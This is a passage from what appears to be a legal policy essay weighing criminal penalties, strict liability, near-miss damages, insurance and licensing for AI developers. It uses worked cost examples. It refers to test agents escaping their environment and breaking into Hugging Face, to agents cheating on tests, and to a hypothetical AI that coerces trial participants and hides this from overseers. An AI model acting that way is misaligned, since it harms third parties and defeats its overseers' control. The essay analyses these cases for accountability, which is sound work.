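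In Slabe's version, an AI system takes the salesman's place. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above a threshold set in the law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could be liable for a model still being tested. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

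Slabe's proposed offence is modelled on Britain's fraud offence but is broader. The British offence requires a human to have committed fraud, while Slabe's requires no underlying crime, so the AI system's intent is irrelevant. It could therefore punish a company for harm that would not have been criminal even if a person had caused it.

The company would have to prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities, but placing the burden of proof on it could decide many cases. If the evidence left jurors 70% sure that the precautions were inadequate, they should acquit in an ordinary criminal trial because they have a reasonable doubt. Under Slabe's offence they should convict, because the company has not shown that its precautions were more likely adequate than not. Slabe justifies this burden on the grounds that the company holds the evidence.

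American courts might object to Slabe's design, which he calls a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed states to make defendants prove some defences, but prosecutors must still prove every element of the crime. A defence lawyer could cite Slabe's description to argue that negligence is really an element, so prosecutors should have to prove it.

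Slabe points out that Congress already punishes some compliance failures. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in a case about its inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. But that offence requires a wilful failure, so it is better support for criminalising bad safeguards than for reversing the burden of proof.

Britain's experience with similar offences is mixed. Companies there have been criminally liable for failing to prevent bribery since 2011, and in 2018 a jury convicted a small refurbishment firm that claimed its anti-bribery procedures were adequate. Larger companies have usually settled. Rolls-Royce avoided a British conviction for bribery in 2017 by agreeing to pay about £497 million. Prosecutors first charged a company with failing to prevent tax evasion in 2025, eight years after that offence took effect. Nobody seems to have shown that these laws reduced bribery or tax evasion.

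Slabe accepts that such offences rarely produce convictions and says their purpose is to change how the industry behaves. A few large settlements might achieve this even without trials, as fines on paper mills changed the behaviour of neighbouring mills. But the offence he proposes would apply only after serious harm, so a developer could run careless tests for years without risking prosecution as long as no such harm occurred.

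### Treating the AI system as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the rules for attributing crimes to companies instead of creating a new offence. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from its conduct, the law should treat that conduct as the company's own. The ordinary rules on corporate crime would then apply. Courts could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, so they would not have to decide whether software has a mind.

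Holding companies liable for an AI system's acts as they would be for an employee's would be simpler than writing a new AI offence for every kind of harm. It would also stop companies from escaping liability by handing work to an AI system. For example, a bank that would be guilty if a human trader manipulated a market shouldn't be innocent just because it used an AI trading agent.

Slabe prefers a new offence partly because, under *respondeat superior*, a company's precautions do not affect its guilt. He also thinks the pattern needed to infer a state of mind could be hard to prove, since investigating AI systems is complex and expensive. Finally, prosecutors would still have to fit what the system did to the elements of an existing crime.

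His first reason is the strongest for deterrence. If precautions cannot prevent a conviction, a company benefits from them only by having fewer incidents. That may be enough if safeguards work well and cost little, but a defence gives the company another reason to pay for them. Prosecutors could soften Diamantis's rule by declining to charge careful companies, but those companies would be relying on the prosecutors' discretion.

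A test based on control is also hard to apply to escaped agents. A developer could argue that it no longer controlled an agent that had broken out of its test environment. Unless courts counted the developer's earlier power to restrain or switch off the agent as control, the rule would fail in the cases where it is most needed.

### If the July break-in happened again

The Constitution forbids retrospective criminal laws, so none of these proposals could apply to the July break-in, though they could apply to a repeat of it.

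The AI Agent Accountability Act would give prosecutors the best chance of convicting OpenAI. The company was running the agents itself, and it plainly knew they had some hacking skills because it was testing those skills. Current law defines damage narrowly, but loss includes the victim's reasonable cost of responding, and Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion. The trial would therefore focus on OpenAI's safeguards. Prosecutors would need records of the test environment, the reduced restrictions on the models and the missed warnings, and experts to explain what a careful developer would have done. OpenAI could reply that its rivals used similar controls.

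Earlier incidents could strengthen the case. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new accounts. Dickinson Wright notes that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI was investigating. If OpenAI's staff had known about such an attack before the July test, a jury would find it harder to accept that the safeguards were reasonable.

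An individual's conviction would be much less certain. The person most at risk would be a manager who knew what the agents could do, had authority over the test and approved inadequate isolation. A chief executive who had never seen the test plan would be harder to convict. Senior people are easier to pursue in civil court. Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman personally alongside OpenAI, but the suit seeks an injunction rather than a prison sentence.

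Under Slabe's offence, the result would depend on the harm threshold. The known harm in July was small. If the threshold were $1 billion, like the FRONTIER Act's property-damage figure, OpenAI would not be convicted. If it were a few thousand dollars of response costs, prosecutors could probably meet it, and OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The missed warnings would make that difficult. No individual would be convicted, because the offence applies only to companies.

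Diamantis's rule could make OpenAI guilty under existing hacking law. The company has acknowledged other losses of control, which might help establish a pattern. But OpenAI could dispute that it controlled the agents or benefited from them, since agents that cheat on a test spoil its results.

The superintelligence ban would apply only if prosecutors proved that the models met one of its definitions. If the pause were in force, however, running the test might itself be a crime, and executives who had knowingly authorised it could go to prison even if the agents never escaped.

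### Objections to prosecuting developers

Opponents say criminal liability would help China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that, at a hearing about rogue agents, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay competitive. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes a similar complaint about earlier Hawley bills, one of which would have made it easier to sue AI companies.

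How much a criminal penalty would help Chinese developers compete depends on the offence. An American ban on superintelligence could give them a large advantage unless China accepted one too, which is why Sanders and Casar also want international agreements and export controls. A duty to seal test environments would put American developers at much less of a disadvantage. OpenAI says it has already slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards, so a modest legal duty might add little delay. Better protection for weights would also make it harder for China to copy American models, but the AI Agent Accountability Act, as reported, covers hacking by agents, not stolen weights.

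Some critics think the law should punish the person who misuses a tool, not its maker. RedState, a conservative website, compares Hawley's bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison doesn't fit the July break-in, because OpenAI built and ran the agents, and no user told them to attack Hugging Face.

The argument against punishing the developer is more persuasive where a customer deliberately tricks a model into attacking a hospital, because the customer is clearly guilty and the developer may have done its best. But unlike a carmaker, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers' requests and close their accounts. A fair offence would take account of that ability without assuming that safeguards were unreasonable just because someone got past them. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal and technology experts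 similarly cautioned against assigning criminal intent to a developer merely because its agent broke the law.

Small developers object that a large company can afford security staff and lawyers, while a start-up may give up on a useful product. Developers that publish their weights add that they cannot stop strangers from removing the safeguards, and that after several groups have modified a model, it may be unclear whose failure caused the harm. The civil bills partly avoid these problems through size limits. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. MeriTalk's account of the Hawley–Murphy bill mentions no such limit.

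However, a size limit would exempt the companies for which the economic case for criminal penalties is strongest, because small companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe). A limit based on the model's capabilities would be better targeted, because it would exempt a start-up with a harmless model but not one with a model that could crash a hospital's computer systems. The law could also require developers that publish weights to take reasonable precautions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before publication, instead of requiring controls that are impossible afterwards.

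The vagueness of "reasonable safeguards" is a more serious problem for a criminal law than for a civil one, because people should be able to tell in advance what could send them to prison. American courts allow some vagueness in criminal laws. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld the criminal provisions of the Sherman Act even though defendants had to judge which restraints on trade were unreasonable. But companies then had much longer experience of ordinary commerce than anyone now has of containing AI agents.

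Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty. Britain published guidance on fraud prevention almost ten months before its new offence took effect. In the United States, the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, work out how organisations can find and control the AI agents on their systems, according to WLRN. Congress could protect developers that followed such standards, but it would have to keep the standards up to date. Otherwise a developer might meet an old standard while knowing that its new model could defeat it.

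A broad offence would also let prosecutors choose which developers to charge. If most of the industry used weak controls, the government could prosecute a company that had criticised it and ignore a friendlier rival. Courts would offer little protection, because under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) a defendant who claims selective prosecution must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position, and must do so even to obtain the government's records. The danger is greater in AI because the White House already has considerable influence over developers. Politico reported in July that the White House had recently restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

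The FRONTIER Act would limit this influence in one respect. Officials, including the president, would have to use the bill's emergency procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require written reasons, and the developer could challenge it in court. Congress could put a similar check on prosecutions by requiring a referral from an independent safety agency before anyone brought charges. That would make both politically motivated and justified cases harder to bring, so developers would have less reason to expect punishment.

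## How rare catastrophic harm changes the calculation

Many people who want criminal penalties for AI developers worry about disasters far larger than the July break-in, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a national power grid. Such a disaster is unlikely in any one year and could cost more than any company owns. Both facts weaken a penalty that applies only after the harm, whether prison or damages.

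### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer is about to train a powerful model and can pay $2 billion for a precaution, such as a fully isolated test environment. Without the precaution, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause $5 trillion of harm. The precaution removes that risk. The developer can pay at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt.

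The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $1 billion. The company is therefore $1 billion better off on average if it skips the precaution, and an executive who owns 1% of the shares is $10 million better off.

Suppose the executive could go to prison, and would pay $100 million to avoid it. If the offence is harm-based and prosecutors would convict him after 30% of catastrophes, his chance of prison is 3 in 10,000. The expected cost to him is $30,000, which is trivial compared with $10 million. Harsher sentences would not help much. Even if he would give up all his shares, worth about $10 billion, to stay out of prison, the expected cost would be only $3 million.

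The harm-based offence also adds little when the risk of catastrophe is higher. At a risk of 1 in 500, the company's expected liability is $2 billion, so it has a financial reason to buy the precaution even without criminal law. The threat of prison changes the decision only if the risk is very slightly below 1 in 500.

A conduct-based offence works much better. If skipping the precaution is itself a crime and the chance of conviction is 20%, the expected cost of prison is $20 million, twice what the executive would gain, so he buys the precaution. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) likewise treats criminal sanctions as a penalty for egregious breaches of safety rules, which can be punished before anyone is hurt.

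### When the result reverses

The conduct-based offence does not always deter. Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Executive's gain from skipping | Expected cost of prison | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| The chance of conviction is 5% | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| The executive owns 3% of the company | $30 million | $20 million | No |
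| The executive would pay only $40 million to avoid prison | $10 million | $8 million | No |
| Skipping also earns the company $20 billion by letting it launch first | $210 million | $20 million | No |
| Courts also wrongly convict 12% of executives who took the precaution | $10 million | $8 million more than if he took it | No |

The fifth row may be the most realistic, because the delay from a precaution often hurts a developer more than the expense. With $210 million at stake, this executive would skip the precaution even if conviction were certain.

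The last row shows why the legislature must be able to define the precaution in advance. An executive compares his chance of prison if he skips the precaution with his chance if he takes it. Those chances are far apart if the law requires test servers to have no internet connection, but closer together if it only requires developers to act safely, because even a careful executive can't be sure that a jury will agree he did. No rule can require a precaution that nobody has thought of yet.

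The company could also undo the deterrent by paying the executive. Prison costs him $10 million more than he gains, so a bonus of slightly more than $10 million for launching on time would change his mind, and shareholders would still keep most of the $1 billion. The board might not realise it was rewarding a crime. This is a reason to penalise the company as well.

### What else rarity changes

People usually learn the odds of punishment by seeing what happens to others. A developer that skipped the precaution on ten models would still have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and its managers might conclude that the precaution was a waste of money. They also could not learn how courts treat a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier cases. A conduct-based penalty can produce cases every year, as fines did for paper mills.

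Without that experience, executives must judge the risk themselves. If they put it at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, they will think the precaution saves the company only $100 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability may favour the wrong companies, because those that most underestimate the danger of their models will be the most eager to release them. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

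Competition makes this worse. If one company skimps on safety, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. A developer can also increase the competitive pressure without breaking any rule. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model and helps others catch up. If the leading developers then hurry and one of them causes a disaster, the victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the details.

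Nobody could sue or prosecute after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still stop the legal system from working. The 30% chance of conviction in the example may therefore be reasonable for a disaster that kills thousands of people, but the chance falls towards zero as the harm grows.

### Fining the company for the same conduct

The conduct-based offence in the example deters because it applies before the harm, and a civil penalty can also apply before the harm. The company gains $1 billion by skipping the precaution, so if regulators catch 20% of violations, a fine of more than $5 billion makes skipping unprofitable. This company can easily pay such a fine, so a legislature would not need to threaten anyone with prison.

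The penalties now before Congress are too small for this case. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily penalties would take more than 13 years to reach $5 billion, and the AI Kill Switch Act's would take 250 days. Under the EU's limit of 3% of turnover, a company would need annual sales of at least about $167 billion to owe that much.

Prison is more useful against a small developer. Suppose a start-up can save $200 million by skipping a precaution but can pay only $500 million in fines. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected fine is at most $100 million, so it skips the precaution. A manager with 1% of the shares gains only about $2 million, so the $20 million expected cost of prison would deter him. But a founder with 20% gains about $40 million and would take the risk. Start-ups often have founders with large stakes, so even here the threat of prison may not deter the person in charge.

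### Strict liability

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, which means that taking care is no defence. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that strict liability should cover advanced AI too, because capable models pose some risk to computer systems however careful their developers are. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, whereas the July intrusions involved data.

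Legislators could settle the question by statute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make developers of the largest models strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer that published its weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to customers.

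Proposals in Congress would also help victims sue. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue over harm those systems cause (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

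Such laws would make a developer more likely to pay, but they would not increase the amount it can pay. The company in the example already expected to lose everything after a catastrophe, so strict liability leaves its $1 billion gain unchanged. Strict liability helps more when the company can afford to pay for the harm. Suppose a $500 million precaution removes a 1-in-1,000 risk of $800 billion in harm. If victims could prove fault only half the time, the company's expected liability would be $400 million, and it would skip the precaution. Under strict liability, its expected liability would be $800 million, and it would take the precaution.

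For a developer close to bankruptcy, strict liability can even be worse than negligence, which makes a developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a company with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm and must choose a safety programme. The programmes, costs and risks in this table are his, and the other figures are calculated from them.

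| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Company's expected liability | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

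The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the company does best with the basic one. Under a negligence rule, a company that meets the required standard owes nothing. If courts required the advanced programme, the company would choose it, because it would cost $50 million, less than the $60 million total cost of the basic one.

Ramakrishnan thinks that a negligence rule also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. But by his figures the incentive is too weak, because the comprehensive programme would cost the company $200 million, while the basic programme's total cost is $60 million. A penalty for not adopting the comprehensive programme could make up the $140 million difference. If inspectors caught half of all violations, any fine above $280 million would be enough, and the company could pay it.

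Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose the $1 trillion developer in the first example has already caused a disaster and expects to owe $900 billion. It has only $100 billion left to lose, so the precaution is now worth just $100 million to it, and it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Prison has an advantage over damages here if the offence covers the new risk itself and not just its consequences, because the executives would still have their freedom to lose.

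Both rules can also reward a developer for making harm harder to trace. An attack that uses a model on the developer's own servers may be traceable through the logs, but if the attacker downloads the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that under a negligence rule, a jury could at least hold a risky release against the developer.

### Damages for near misses

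Law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make developers pay for risking a catastrophe, even if it doesn't happen. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion of expected harm. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million in punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

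The $2 billion award is the right size only if a near miss was certain. If the developer had put the chance of a near miss at one in ten, its expected payment would have been $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the developer take the full risk into account.

In the example, the company ignores $4 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm. Suppose skipping the precaution also carries a 1% chance of a near miss, ten times the chance of a catastrophe. Punitive damages of $400 billion after a near miss would add $4 billion to the company's expected costs. The company could pay that much, so it would buy the precaution. If near misses were only as common as catastrophes, the award would have to be $4 trillion, which the company could not pay.

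Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as the greatest insurable loss. If there are only ten near misses, punitive damages probably can't deter developers from taking the most extreme risks.

Near-miss damages have one advantage over prison: a court can keep increasing them until the company runs out of money. If prosecutors convicted the executive after 30% of near misses, his expected cost would still be only $300,000. To make up for the rarity of near misses, a court would have to multiply his sentence to more years than anyone could live to serve.

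Punitive awards this large face serious legal obstacles. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects would be hard to prove in most cases of AI harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, and a $400 billion award after an accident that caused $10 million of harm would be 40,000 times. A legislature could drop the requirement to prove malice or recklessness, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

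In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could estimate the unrealised risk consistently, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has more evidence than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He has a point, but the jury would still have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 from a single accident, and the award would differ tenfold depending on which it chose.

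Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledges this problem in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. He suggests that awards should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

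Finally, a court can award damages only if somebody sues. The July break-in looks like a near miss, but Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's three victims had not noticed the intrusions. In the example, if victims won damages after only one near miss in 20, the company's chance of paying would be 1 in 2,000. Even if each award took the company's entire $1 trillion, its expected costs would rise by only $500 million, and it would skip the precaution.

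### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Insurance replaces a rare future loss with a yearly premium. If the developer had to insure the full $5 trillion, a fair premium would be $5 billion higher without the precaution, so the developer would save money by spending $2 billion on it. An insurer might also correct an overconfident executive, because it would lose money if it accepted his estimate of the risk and he was wrong. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself would not be allowed to deploy its model.

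No insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have combined capital of less than $1 trillion. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically limit what they will pay, and that some researchers doubt how well insurers monitor their customers. Pricing would also be difficult. According to Keith, experts on an October 2026 panel pointed out that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may have similar weaknesses. An insurer with ten AI customers could then face ten claims at once, which rarely happens with factory fires.

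If nobody could buy insurance for the full harm, requiring it would in effect ban the model. The government could instead require a policy of, say, $50 billion. Skipping the precaution would then raise the premium by about $50 million, which would not be enough to make the developer take the precaution.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Operators of American reactors must buy private insurance. If an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. The Act caps their total liability, currently at about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about damages above that.

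A similar cap of $16 billion would weaken deterrence in the example, because the precaution would save the developer only $16 million in expected liability, compared with $1 billion under ordinary law. Weil rejects the scheme for this reason, arguing that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Reactor operators also have to follow detailed safety rules, and Weil says that experts know how to make reactors safe but not arbitrarily capable AI systems.

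The shared fund is a more promising feature because it gives companies a reason to watch one another. An article in Lawfare proposes shared residual liability for leading AI companies. Suppose four other developers each had to pay up to $1 trillion if the first developer's model caused a catastrophe. Each would face an expected loss of $1 billion from the first developer's carelessness, or $4 billion between them, and so have good reason to pressure it into buying the precaution. But they would need to see inside its laboratory, and it would probably refuse to let them in unless the law required it.

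Trout proposes that the government insure developers of large models against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of such disasters. Nuclear operators also paid the government for cover, but their fees were proportional to a reactor's maximum power, so careful operators paid no less. To estimate the risk from a training run, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay the most to those whose answers turned out to be more common than the other respondents had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Developers would still have a reason to lie about their own models, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting its fee.

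Suppose the developer in the example remains liable for the first $1 trillion of harm and pays a fee for the $4 trillion above that. If the experts estimate the risk correctly, the fee is $4 billion higher without the precaution. The developer would have a reason to buy the precaution unless the experts underestimated the risk more than fourfold. That margin is generous by most standards, but perhaps not for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The government would also have to check that a developer claiming a lower fee had taken the precaution.

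### Licences and the power to stop a release

A licensing system requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a dangerous model. In the example, the regulator would refuse permission until the developer had installed the precaution. Nobody would need to wait for an accident or estimate how much an executive would pay to avoid prison. Weil generally prefers liability, but suggests that governments may need a system like the one for approving new drugs if near misses turn out to be rare.

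A power to stop individual launches is weaker than a licensing system if officials check only some launches. Suppose inspectors find the missing precaution one time in five and only order the developer to install it. In those cases the developer loses the $1 billion it gained by skipping the precaution but pays nothing more, so skipping it is still worth $800 million on average. If a stopped launch also cost the developer $10 billion in lost sales, skipping the precaution would lose it $1.2 billion on average, and it would install the precaution beforehand.

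Under a licensing system, officials check every model. Even if they missed one violation in ten, breaking the rules would earn a developer only $100 million on average, so a $120 million fine in the other nine cases would make it unprofitable. The FRONTIER Act would require less. According to Capitol Releases, developers would have to file transparency reports before deployment but would not need permission outside an emergency.

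Licensing also has drawbacks. In the example, the precaution's benefit to society exceeds its cost by $3 billion, so society would be worse off if licensing delayed a useful model long enough to lose more than that. Weil says that strict regulation has almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, although high building costs and cheap gas also discouraged new reactors. Regulators might also approve a dangerous model because nobody knew which precaution it needed. A licence required only for public release would not have prevented the July break-in, which began during internal testing.

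A licensing system also needs a penalty for developers that ignore it. A fine may be enough to deter a large company, but it may take the threat of prison to deter a start-up with nothing to lose, or an executive who expects an unlicensed model to make him very rich. The offence would be fairly easy to prove, because prosecutors would only have to show that the defendant knew he needed a licence and trained or released the model without one. Large training runs are also hard to hide, so the chance of conviction could be well above the 20% in the example.
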